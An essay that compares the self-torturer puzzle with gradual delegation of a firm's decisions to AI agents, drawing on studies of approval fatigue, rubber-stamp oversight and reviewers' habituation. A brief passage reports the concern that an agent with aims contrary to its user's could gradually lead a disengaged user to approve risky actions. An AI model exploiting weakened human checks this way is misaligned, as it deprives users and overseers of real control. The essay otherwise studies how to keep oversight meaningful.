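# How stepwise delegation to AI differs from the self-torturer's dial

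## The self-torturer's puzzle and what delegation would have to share with it

The puzzle of the self-torturer is a thought experiment about a person who takes a long series of small steps, each of which looks worth taking, and ends up in a terrible position. It belongs to the theory of rational choice, a field between philosophy and economics that studies which patterns of preference and decision make sense. The philosopher Warren Quinn introduced it in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), and later writers have applied it to smoking, overeating and carbon emissions. A company that passes its decisions to an artificial intelligence (AI) a few at a time can seem to be in the same position. Whether it is depends on the details of Quinn's case, some of which people tend to leave out when they retell it.

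### Quinn's case

*The puzzle of the self-torturer*, as printed in Quinn's collected essays (1994), opens with a medical device that applies electric current to the body in increments too small for the wearer to feel. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. A man whom Quinn calls the self-torturer agrees to wear a portable version, with the dial starting at 0. Each week, he may first experiment freely with different settings and compare them, after which the dial returns to where it was. He then either stays put or advances by one setting. He receives $10,000 for each advance and "may never retreat".

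Adjacent settings of the dial are indiscriminable for him, meaning that he cannot tell them apart by comparing them directly. Settings far apart do feel different, and the highest ones hurt so much that he would gladly give up his fortune to return to 0. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, puts that fortune at $10,000,000 for the full thousand steps, which take a little over nineteen years at one step a week. White also addresses the doubt that increments nobody can feel could add up to so much pain. Because the device stays on for the rest of the man's life, the pain at any given moment need not be especially intense. Constant pain over decades would be enough to spoil whatever the money could buy.

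Quinn rules out ignorance and weakness of will, either of which would easily explain the outcome. Portmore (2018), in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, collects the assumptions from Quinn's text: the self-torturer is rational and fully informed, he will remain so, and at every setting he can advance by one and then stop. Quinn writes that "no inability stands in his way."

### How the preferences form a cycle

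Take any two adjacent settings. They feel the same, and the higher one comes with another $10,000. So he prefers stopping at 1 to stopping at 0, stopping at 2 to stopping at 1, and so on up to the last pair, 999 and 1,000. But he also prefers stopping at 0 to stopping at 1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) writes this as a loop, where x < y means that he prefers y to x:

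0 < 1 < 2 < … < 999 < 1,000 < 0

These preferences are cyclic because he prefers each setting to the one before it, yet prefers the first setting to the last. They violate transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers x to y, and y to z, also prefers x to z. Since he prefers 2 to 1 and 1 to 0, transitivity requires him to prefer 2 to 0. Since he also prefers 3 to 2, he must prefer 3 to 0. After 999 such inferences, he ought to prefer 1,000 to 0, but he doesn't. There is also no identifiable point where the inferences go wrong. In the passage that Portmore quotes, Quinn says that no one could determine by observation a first setting that the man likes less than 0.

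Standard rational choice theory has no room for such a person. Its central idea is that a rational agent's preferences fit a utility function u, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For the self-torturer that would require

u(0) < u(1) < u(2) < … < u(1,000) and also u(1,000) < u(0),

from which it follows that u(0) is smaller than itself. No set of numbers can do this. The practical side of the same problem is that he cannot simply pick the setting he likes best, because for every setting there is another that he prefers.

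The money pump is a well-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational, and Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives a version with only three options. A coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers less sugar. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. If the drinker starts with the one-lump cup, a trader can offer to swap it for the three-lump cup, then that for the two-lump cup, and finally charge a small fee to swap back to one lump. The drinker accepts every offer and ends up with the original cup and less money. Gustafsson grants the objection that someone who foresaw this whole series would turn down one of the trades, but constructs other series of offers in which foresight does not help.

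There is a serious case against the self-torturer, but he is a puzzle because his preferences seem so ordinary. Most people want more money, and most would refuse any sum to live in agony. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012) express the difficulty as a conflict between three plausible claims.

1. If the self-torturer faced any single pair of adjacent settings in isolation, he would choose the higher one and take the money.
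2. There is at least one setting from which he would prefer to be back at the start, and he would pay extra to get there.
3. These preferences are not irrational, whether one considers them singly or together.

Standard theory cannot accept all three. Tenenbaum and Raffman note that there is little use in disputing what the self-torturer would choose, since anyone can stipulate a person who behaves this way. Defenders of the theory therefore usually say that his preferences are irrational. Tenenbaum and Raffman think an appeal to transitivity alone does not justify this, because it does not explain why the preferences look sensible. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, sets out a fuller defence, on which some step must make the self-torturer worse off, whether or not he can feel it. White takes the other side. He holds that the case works only if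 it makes sense to prefer the higher of any two adjacent settings, and that denying this means denying that there is a puzzle.

### Seven conditions

Quinn's case has seven features that bear on the comparison with delegation. Five are in the description of the device and its effects, and the other two (stable preferences and settings that stay the same) are assumptions in the reasoning.

1. The steps are imperceptible. The self-torturer cannot tell adjacent settings apart even when he tries one straight after the other. Budolfson's wording is a little weaker: the wearer cannot distinguish them "with any confidence" by feel alone.

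2. The reward is constant. The tenth step and the nine-hundredth both bring $10,000. The amount itself matters less (Tenenbaum and Raffman make it $100,000), but because it never changes, whatever speaks for one step seems to speak equally for the next.

3. The endpoint, the last setting of the dial, is worse than the start for the person who received the money. The man who collects the $10,000,000 is the man in pain, so this is not a story about somebody who profits while others pay.

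4. There is a free trial. Every week he can find out what the settings ahead feel like, including the very last, and come back at no cost.

5. His preferences are stable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates his trouble from that of a person who means to save for retirement but prefers to spend whenever the moment to save arrives. The would-be saver's preferences reverse as time passes. The self-torturer wants comfort and money in the same proportions throughout, and Portmore adds the assumption that he has no power to change his preferences.

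6. Each setting stays the same while he sits on it. If he stops at 300, then 300 feels no different ten years later. Quinn does not list this among the terms of the deal, but the weekly comparisons would be of little use without it, since the pain he sampled would not be the pain he had to live with.

7. He cannot retreat, that is, return to a lower setting.

The endpoint condition must require more than that he ends up somewhere he likes less than an alternative, because with cyclic preferences that is true wherever he stops, even at 0, since he prefers 1. Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, accordingly calls it very misleading to present the puzzle as one in which rational choices foreseeably lead to an option that serves his preferences worse than the one he started with. In her later book *Choosing Well*, which Budolfson discusses, she sorts the settings into categories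 such as terrible and fantastic. The man can still avoid a terrible setting when great ones are available. This sets a fairly high bar for the comparison with delegation. Full delegation would have to be so bad that the company would give up everything it had gained to be back at the beginning, not just worse, on reflection, than some other arrangement.

Loose retellings omit the rule that the self-torturer can't go back to a lower setting. Even Tenenbaum and Raffman leave it out of their opening summary, but they include it in their detailed description, where the wearer "never has the option to return to a previous, lower setting". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Budolfson both say that he can never *permanently* return, which leaves room for the weekly trial.

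The case would be different without the ban on turning back. If the self-torturer could turn the dial back and keep the money, he would climb to 1,000, switch the device off and have ten million dollars after some very unpleasant years. If he instead had to hand back $10,000 for every setting he came down, he could still undo the harm whenever he liked by coming down far enough in one go. Coming down one setting at a time would be harder, because each step would cost him $10,000 and bring no relief he could feel. The same reasoning that took him up would then keep him there, even though the device allowed him to come down.

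### From the dial to delegation

Quinn wrote of the self-torturer that "most of us are like him in one way or another." His example was food, where one more bite gives pleasure without making anyone look fatter, but very many bites do make a person look fatter. White describes a doughnut shop on his way to the train. Portmore's example is a public official who must decide how many citizens to order to cut their carbon emissions, and who would always rather exempt one more. Handing decisions to an AI bit by bit is a natural addition to this list. Each transfer saves some effort and seems to change almost nothing, but a long enough run of them leaves a person or an organisation deciding nothing.

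The same pattern appears at a much larger scale in writing about the risks of AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyzes how AI could destroy humanity or leave it powerless, includes a route called "accumulated delegation". Individual decisions could each be reasonable while their combined effects weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise objectives. The analysis counts this as permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost, for good, any realistic means of regaining their influence. Dependence on AI or temporary delegation is not enough. Here too, much depends on whether retreat is possible. But Quinn's case requires more than reasonable steps with a bad combined result, and many situations fit that pattern without meeting the seven conditions.

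A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI makes decisions. A handover is a step in which the principal passes further decisions, or the checking of them, to the AI. The delegation level, p, is the share of the principal's decisions that the AI makes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The endpoint of delegation is p = 1, which corresponds to setting 1,000 on the self-torturer's dial. Retreat means taking decisions back from the AI.

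An invented example makes this concrete. A food wholesaler makes 200 decisions a week about purchasing, pricing and credit: how many crates of tomatoes to order from a certain grower, what to charge for olive oil, whether to give a new restaurant thirty days to pay. The firm hands these decisions to an AI in 100 handovers of two decisions each. After k handovers the AI has 2k of the 200 decisions, so

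p = 2k / 200 = k / 100,

and each handover raises p by 0.01. Adjacent settings are now two delegation levels one handover apart, such as 0.36 and 0.37. If the firm takes one step a week, as the self-torturer does, it reaches the endpoint in just under two years.

The AI's permission changes over the hundred handovers. For the first 25, the AI only suggests, and an employee reads each suggestion and decides whether to act on it. From the 26th, the AI acts by itself once an employee has approved. From the 51st it acts first and reports afterwards, and from the 76th it acts without reporting. Each new permission also covers the decisions the AI already had, so by the end the AI makes all 200 decisions and nobody reads any of them. The 26th, 51st and 76th handovers therefore transfer more than the other 97 do. The dial has no such jumps, since each setting adds only a tiny increment of current.

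The delegation level does not capture everything about who is in charge. In this example a decision counts towards p once the AI works out the answer that the firm goes on to use, even if an employee signs it off. This overstates the AI's control while it only suggests answers, but may understate it at the approval stage, because an employee's signature can mean less than it appears to. By the 50th handover the wholesaler's staff have 100 approvals to give every week. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on how people and AI systems can safely assign tasks to AI, warns that overseers who receive too many requests for verification may fall back on approving by rule of thumb, keeping nominal authority over decisions they no longer really examine. So the wholesaler could have given up most of its control some time before its written permissions showed this.

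For the wholesaler to be in the self-torturer's position, all of the following would have to be true.

| Condition | What it would mean for the wholesaler |
|---|---|
| Imperceptible steps | Managers who compared a week at p = 0.36 with a week at p = 0.37 could not tell which was which |
| Constant reward | The hundredth handover benefits the firm as much as the first |
| Endpoint worse than the start | At p = 1 the firm would give up all it had gained from the AI to make its own 200 decisions again |
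| Free trial | The firm can run at p = 0.9 or p = 1 for a while, learn what that is like, and come back unchanged |
| Stable preferences | The firm wants the same things from its purchasing, pricing and credit at p = 1 as it did at p = 0 |
| Settings that stay the same | A firm that stops at p = 0.6 finds that level no better and no worse years later |
| No retreat | The firm can never take a decision back from the AI |

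Delegation can be safer or more dangerous than the dial, depending on which condition fails. If the wholesaler can take decisions back, it can correct the mistake of going too far. If a delegation level does not stay the same, the wholesaler may be worse off than the self-torturer in one respect. He can stop at a tolerable setting and count on it to stay tolerable, whereas a wholesaler that stops at p = 0.6 could keep getting worse off without handing over any more decisions, for instance because its buyers lose skills they no longer practise.

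## Whether a principal can tell one handover from the next

The self-torturer always knows that he has taken a step, because he turns the dial himself. Only the effect on his body escapes him. Handovers are less simple, because a principal can notice one part of a handover and miss another. It helps to keep three things apart:

- **The act.** The principal gives the AI a further decision, or stops checking one.
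- **The result.** Orders, prices and bad debts turn out differently in the following weeks, or they don't.
- **The capacity.** The principal's staff keep or lose the skill to decide for themselves, and the principal keeps or loses practical control over the AI.

In Quinn's case, the man knows each time he turns the dial up a setting, but he cannot feel the difference it makes. Loss of capacity plays no part, because the current never dulls his judgement or his ability to compare settings.

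Suppose the wholesaler moves from p = 0.36 to p = 0.37 by letting the AI place the weekly lemon order and set the price of tinned chickpeas. The manager who arranges this knows it has happened. But if the AI decides about as well as the buyer did, the manager won't see a difference in the following week, since weeks vary anyway with the weather and the holidays, though statistics might detect one. The effects of a handover can also appear suddenly. The lemon order may attract no attention for eight months, until the AI orders 400 crates instead of 40, a tired employee approves the order, and everyone in the warehouse notices the mistake.

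Changes in capacity are even harder to notice. A buyer who leaves one week's lemon order to the AI loses nothing that anyone could measure. If the buyer's skill fades over a hundred such weeks, no one will notice until it is needed.

### Handovers that nobody could miss

Many handovers are distinct and easy to notice. When the wholesaler makes its 51st handover, the AI stops asking for approval, and employees who used to give 100 approvals a week now give none. Somebody has to change a setting, tell the staff and probably find them other work.

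*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a scale for such changes. An agent here is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending an order, as well as producing text. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and distinguishes five levels by the role left to the user. The wholesaler's four permissions fit the scale roughly as follows.

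| Level and user's role | What the user does | Nearest permission at the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Handovers 1–25: the AI suggests, an employee decides |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares planning and work with the agent, and can take over at any time | None |
| 3. Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | None |
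| 4. Approver | Clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions | Handovers 26–50: the AI acts once an employee approves |
| 5. Observer | Reads activity logs and can switch the agent off | Handovers 51–75: the AI acts, then reports; 76–100: it acts without reporting |

The middle levels are empty because ordering lemons involves no long plan for a person and an AI to work on together. An agent at level 4 asks only when it is stuck or when an action matters, whereas the wholesaler's AI asks about everything until the 51st handover, so it has less autonomy than the label "approver" suggests. At the top, the scale also does not distinguish a manager who reads the log every morning from one who never opens it, which is the difference the wholesaler's 76th handover makes.

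Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Even a very capable agent can be required to ask before every action. If so, a person chooses each move up the scale, and an organisation can attach conditions to it. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, to be renewed whenever the agent's tools or surroundings change. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts the five levels and calls for more rigorous governance at the higher ones.

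The boundaries between the five roles may be less obvious to users than they look in a table. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, piloted a survey of software developers with these roles as answer options. Participants found them difficult and slow to interpret, and the researchers replaced them with a plain scale from close supervision to independent work.

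The self-torturer's dial moves only when he turns it, but someone other than the principal sometimes makes a handover to AI. Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software, used to ask its user before each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, new sessions on several subscription plans would instead start with an automated classifier that reviews each action and blocks those it judges irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The company thus handed over the checking for every user on those plans who had not chosen a default. It did not hide the change, since it promised a notice in the product, and users can switch back.

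### Drift within one permission

A permission does not fix how carefully people use it. Suppose the wholesaler stops for good after the 50th handover, at p = 0.5, and employees at first spend three minutes checking each decision before approving it. If the average check gets two seconds shorter every week, employees spend no time checking after ninety weeks, although p is still 0.5 and the written permissions have not changed. Passing on the checking of decisions is also part of a handover, so the firm has kept making handovers that nobody decided to make.

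This is worse than Quinn's case. The self-torturer can resolve to stop at 300 because he can read the dial, whereas the wholesaler believes it has already stopped.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* treats the agent's autonomy and the principal's monitoring as separate dimensions of delegation, and here only the monitoring changes. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem for agents whose users act as approvers. They also warn that an agent with aims contrary to its user's could gradually get a disengaged user to approve risky actions.

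An employee can have good reason to spend less time checking an AI's output as the AI improves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models how long a worker should spend on these checks, and in its model the best checking time falls linearly with the logarithm of the error rate. Suppose, for illustration, that each minute of checking catches half of the remaining mistakes, and that another minute stops being worthwhile once only 1% of decisions are wrong. If the AI gets 8% of decisions wrong, the employee should check for three minutes, which cuts the errors to 4%, then 2%, then 1%. If the AI improves to 4%, two minutes are enough, and at 1% the employee has no reason to check at all. In every case 1% of decisions are still wrong after any checking, so the firm's results stay the same even when the employee becomes a rubber stamp.

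Now suppose the employee believes the error rate is 2% when it is really 8%. One minute of checking seems right, and 4% of decisions go out wrong. *Counting the Bandages* predicts that such over-trust makes work faster but worse. The exact logarithmic rule depends on how checking finds mistakes, but over-trust still had this effect in 11 of 12 comparisons under other assumptions. The employee cannot easily tell whether they are checking less for good reason or because they trust the AI too much, since the work speeds up either way and they don't see the mistakes that get through.

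People do not reliably notice when their own checking lapses. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Some skipped checks on purpose when little was at stake. Another said that under pressure "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Several noticed the lapse only when something went wrong, such as when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

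The same researchers then gave 36 people six programming tasks each and a coding agent to use. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the supplied automatic checks did not catch. The instructions had warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants failed to find and fix the mistake in 43 of the 71 such tasks with usable results, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had some sense of how hard they had looked, since they rated their own thoroughness at 3.49 on average when they missed the mistake and 4.14 when they caught it. An employer may therefore learn more by asking "how carefully did you check?" than "are you sure?"

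Software can also treat a habit of approving as standing permission. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they respond when an agent asks for permission. They warn designers not to read repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may come from fatigue. If the wholesaler's system stopped asking about lemons after fifty quick approvals in a row, it might have gained that authority only because an employee was tired of being asked.

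### How oversight changes with experience

Detailed figures exist mainly for programming, where agents spread first. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers interactive use of Claude Code by people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had gradually risen to more than 40%. But users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience. Counting a turn as the work an agent does between starting and stopping, users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

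Anthropic reads this as a change of method. Beginners approve each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. The company concedes that experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default at the time pushed beginners towards approving everything. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* read the same figures more cautiously, stressing that experienced users do not step in much more often. Even at 9%, about ten turns in eleven run without interruption. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Much of this is steering, which does not replace checking each action before it happens.

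The length of the longest turns seems to have drifted upward. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed around 45 seconds. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models alone probably do not explain it. It has partly reversed since mid-January, which Anthropic attributes to new users and a return to ordinary work after the holidays.

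Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes close to measuring the delegation level p. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attributed each one to the person or to the AI. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and about 20% of those on how to do it, which puts p near 0.3 for planning and 0.8 for execution. One instruction set off about ten actions on average, with five in typical novice sessions and twelve in expert ones. So a user may knowingly hand over a task without seeing how many smaller decisions go with it.

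The figures Anthropic published with the August change give less reason to trust approval as a safeguard. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to act. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so the number alone proves little, but the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas the automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

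That last comparison is the most direct evidence of drift within a single permission, and the drift took one sitting. But each tester encountered only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points, and nobody's own project was at risk. Anthropic also published the results to support a change to its own product.

Independent data covering a longer period suggest the same thing. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews of AI-written code in open-source projects, made by 400 repeat reviewers over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8% in the later part. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' first tenth of reviews and their last. General leniency does not explain this, because approval of human-written code in the same projects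 went down. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they had no measure of whether the AI's code improved, which would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments.

Wu and colleagues found that, among 203 developers, those who gave an agent more autonomy more often approved its actions without close review and used no more safeguards than others. There was no sign that they made up for the extra freedom by looking harder at what the agent still asked them to approve. Careful code review did not carry over to approvals either. Of the developers who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance.

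Growing trust seems too simple an explanation for this. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, found a correlation of just 0.01 between trusting a chatbot and verifying its output. The survey compared people at one moment, so it cannot show how anyone's habits change over time, but it suggests that many people check output from chatbots they trust.

With experience, then, people check fewer individual actions and steer somewhat more. That leaves less of the oversight that would catch a single bad order before it goes out. The loss may be smaller than it sounds, because people approving hundreds of actions were catching very little to begin with.

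### Where a principal could pause

The 97 handovers that leave the AI's permission unchanged meet Quinn's condition, at least in an ordinary week, because the manager knows about the act, sees no difference in the results and cannot detect any loss of capacity. The 26th, 51st and 76th handovers do not meet it, since the staff feel the difference in their working day.

That makes these three handovers natural places to pause. Before the 51st, the firm could count how often an employee changed anything in the last hundred approvals. Developers would like similar pauses within a task. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted this when their instructions were ambiguous. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people do engage when the question is worth their attention.

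A visible failure also makes people check more carefully, though perhaps not for long. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the task just before had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one flawless task came in between. The numbers are small, but a firm that relies on visible failures to keep its staff alert would need them to happen often.

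Drift in checking offers no such place, so the principal has to create one, and Anthropic's experiment suggests how. Once a month the wholesaler could slip an absurd order, say 400 crates of lemons, among the approvals and block it from reaching the grower. The share of planted orders that employees catch would give the firm something like the number on the self-torturer's dial.

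## Whether a difference nobody notices can make a step worse

The wholesaler could plant errors to measure how many its staff still catch. But one handover may change that figure too little for anyone to detect, and Quinn's puzzle depends on treating such a change as no change. The self-torturer cannot tell setting 300 from 301, so he concludes that 301 is no worse and turns the dial for the $10,000. Several attempts to dissolve the puzzle dispute this inference. If the inference fails, a principal cannot conclude that a handover did no harm just because nobody noticed any.

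### Counting descriptions

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, propose a change to the self-torturer's trial. He tries the settings many times in different orders, and each time describes what he feels in words such as "slightly painful" or "moderately painful". He then receives a report of how often he used each description at each setting. Tenenbaum and Raffman illustrate the proposal with two adjacent settings. At the lower one, he chooses the milder description in 96.3% of his answers and the stronger one in the other 3.7%. At the higher one, the figures are 96% and 4%.

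How often he gives each description of his pain must change somewhere on the dial, because he reports no pain at 0 and agony at 1,000. Where the frequencies shift towards the worse descriptions, Arntzenius and McCarthy think he would be unreasonable not to take this as evidence of more pain. Since he cares about pain, he then has something to weigh against the $10,000.

The self-torturer would have great trouble finding such a difference. To tell 96.3% from 96% by the usual statistical standards, he would have to sample each of the two settings about 65,000 times. At a minute per sample, that would take three months, day and night. But he can know that the dial contains such differences without locating one.

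In *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005) develop the argument with a meter that shows only whole kilovolts. If someone raises the voltage in tiny steps, the display must jump from 0 to 1 at one of them. A crude instrument can therefore respond to a tiny change if that change crosses the threshold between two readings.

They also explain how two settings could differ and still seem the same in a direct comparison. Suppose a woman describes each setting as either "great pain" or "very great pain". When she comes straight from 0, she says "great pain" 51% of the time at setting 750 and 49% of the time at 751. When she moves back and forth between 750 and 751, she uses each description half the time at both, so the difference appears only when she starts from a third setting, such as 0.

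The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in a 2011 blog post with the same title as Quinn's paper, describes another indirect comparison. If the self-torturer can tell 3 from 1 but not from 2, then 1 and 2 must differ, even though he cannot tell them apart either. A commenter objected that Quinn also rules out indirect comparisons of this sort. Even without them, settings he cannot tell apart can still differ in pain. Hedden (2020) states this most clearly, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*. "Exactly as painful as" is transitive, unlike "impossible to tell apart from", so if each setting were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first. Hedden compares treating the two relations as equivalent to defining "exactly as hot as" by whether some thermometer gives the same reading.

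### If only the feeling counts

Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the self-torturer might care only about how he feels right now. Even if he would describe 301 differently on some other occasion, that doesn't make him feel a difference now. Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, defends the standard theory against them but concedes that, because pain is bad only because it feels bad, it is hard to see what could justify refusing the money if an increase is truly imperceptible. He leaves that version of the puzzle unsolved.

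Hedden answers by separating the pain from the person's judgement of it. Someone may be in slightly more pain without being in a position to know it, particularly when they are comparing from memory and the pain makes it hard to think. The self-torturer's case depends on whether a person can be in pain without noticing it, which is a hard question in the philosophy of mind.

The harm done by a step of delegation mostly doesn't depend on anyone noticing it, because skill and control, unlike pain, are not sensations. Suppose the AI gets five decisions a week wrong, and employees who used to catch 72% of its mistakes now catch 71.5%. One more mistake then gets through every forty weeks on average. If such a mistake costs $4,000, the firm loses $100 a week, even if no manager connects the loss with the handover that caused it.

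*Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), another post by Chappell, points out that a tiny increase in pain can be a serious harm if it lasts for decades, and could easily outweigh the pleasure of a short massage. Similarly, $100 a week adds up to $52,000 over ten years.

The reply about felt pain still has some force when the principal values an experience for its own sake. A buyer might enjoy haggling with growers over the phone, and if the pleasure feels the same after a handover, perhaps the buyer has lost none of it. But losing such pleasures is a small part of what people worry about when they hand decisions to an AI.

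### Elga's two lotteries

Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, shows that undetectable steps can do harm without relying on anyone's reports of pain. A thousand people each decide whether to raise a hand, and a machine then torments a single victim at a level equal to the number of raised hands. Level 0 is harmless and level 1,000 is horrible, but the victim cannot distinguish any two consecutive levels. The argument that each person may raise a hand depends on two claims:

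- **No Threshold.** No level is worse for the victim than the level just below it.
- **Permissible.** If only one person's well-being is at stake, and an act leaves that person no worse off whatever the circumstances turn out to be, then the act is permissible.

Elga adds three premises to show that both claims cannot be true:

- **Harm.** If it is permissible to subject the victim to one prospect rather than another, then the first is not worse for the victim than the second.
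- **Worsen.** A prospect gets worse if someone replaces a chance of one outcome with an equal chance of a much worse outcome and leaves the other chances as they were.
- **Endpoints.** Level 1,000 is much worse than level 0.

Harm is plausible because only the victim's well-being is at stake. To support Worsen, Elga imagines a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 billion. Nobody would swap it for a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of a year of extreme discomfort. Adding the same prizes, with the same chances, to both tickets would not change that.

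Now take two lotteries, each with 1,000 equally likely tickets. The numbers in the table are the levels at which the machine will run.

| Ticket drawn | 1 | 2 | 3 | … | 999 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | 0 | 1 | 2 | … | 998 | 999 |
| Lottery B | 1 | 2 | 3 | … | 999 | 1,000 |

1. By No Threshold, lottery B is no worse than lottery A whichever ticket comes up. By Permissible, it is therefore permissible to subject the victim to B rather than A.
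2. By Harm, it follows that B is not worse than A.
3. But both lotteries give the same chance of every level from 1 to 999. The only difference is that A offers a chance of level 0 where B offers an equal chance of level 1,000. By Endpoints and Worsen, B is worse than A.
4. The second and third steps contradict each other. If Permissible is true, No Threshold must be false.

The argument does not assume that "exactly as painful as" is transitive, and it does not depend on any particular theory of vagueness. It also does not identify a harmful level. On some theories of vagueness, it is false that every step is harmless, even though it is not true of any particular step that it does harm. Someone could still reject Permissible, but the argument for raising one's hand also depends on it.

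Unlike the self-torturer, Elga's victim gets no money. But each ticket could carry both a setting and the money earned on the way to it, and only one person's well-being would still be at stake. The same four steps then show that the thousand turns of the dial cannot all leave him at least as well off overall, given that a rich life in agony is much worse than the life he started with. A defender of his cyclic preferences would have to make a large concession, that it can be wrong to choose an option that is no worse whichever ticket comes up.

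For the wholesaler, a lottery with 100 tickets is enough. One plan runs the firm at a random delegation level from p = 0 to p = 0.99, and the other at a random level from p = 0.01 to p = 1. The plans differ only in that the first includes no delegation and the second includes full delegation. If full delegation would be much worse for the firm than none, the second plan is worse, so the hundred handovers can't all be harmless, even if no auditor could ever identify a harmful one. The vulnerable premise is that full delegation would be much worse. Quinn can stipulate that the self-torturer ends up in agony, but somebody who worries about delegation has to give reasons for thinking that the firm ends up badly off.

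### Where gains and losses balance

An undetectable loss might still be worth accepting for the money, so the self-torturer also needs to know when the money stops compensating him. Budolfson argues that there must be such a point. The early steps leave the self-torturer better off, so the value of another $10,000 must exceed the badness of the added pain. Near the top of the dial, each step leaves him worse off, so the added pain must outweigh the money. The optimum is somewhere in between, at the setting where the total value of the money exceeds the total badness of the pain by the most. Economists use the same reasoning to find the best level of pollution, beyond which another unit does society more harm than good.

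In Elson's model, each setting brings money worth 5 units of value, while the total badness of the pain grows by about a third. The tenth step adds about 4.4 units of pain, so it is worth taking, but the eleventh adds about 5.8, so the optimum is setting 10. By setting 16, the man is worse off than he was at the start. Elson acknowledges that the exact figures are arbitrary, but other smooth curves that begin with gains and end with an overall loss give the same general picture.

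If Budolfson is right, Quinn is wrong to describe it as rational to prefer the higher of every two adjacent settings, because at the optimum it is rational to prefer staying. In *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* (2016), Chappell reaches the same conclusion by simple arithmetic. If a hundred steps taken together are not worth the money, then the average step does more harm than good, so at least one step must too.

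Chappell argues that the self-torturer must reach a step he should refuse before he reaches a setting at which he would give back all the money, because gains cannot add up to a loss. Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that he must. The disagreement is about whether the value of a series of steps is the sum of the values of the steps.

Tenenbaum and Raffman support their side with the case of Barry, whose chronic back pain is as bad as the pain at a setting where the self-torturer ought to stop. Trustworthy scientists offer Barry $100,000 for a single injection that will make his back worse by an amount too small for him to detect. It seems permissible for him to accept. Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that the self-torturer must stop somewhere in the series, although he may take any one step in isolation.

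Budolfson gives a sharper version of this challenge to his own argument. A technician places someone at the optimal setting and offers a single choice between staying there and advancing one setting for $10,000. The person knows for certain that the higher setting is worse overall, but advancing can still seem reasonable because the extra pain looks insignificant and the money does not. This reaction would rest on the principle that it is rational to prefer an option that is significantly better in one respect and not significantly worse in any other. Budolfson expects many people to reject this principle because someone who applies it repeatedly can end up in agony.

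The offer may be attractive partly because so little is at stake. In Elson's model, the man who takes the eleventh step, one past the optimum, loses less than one unit of the 33 or so he has gained.

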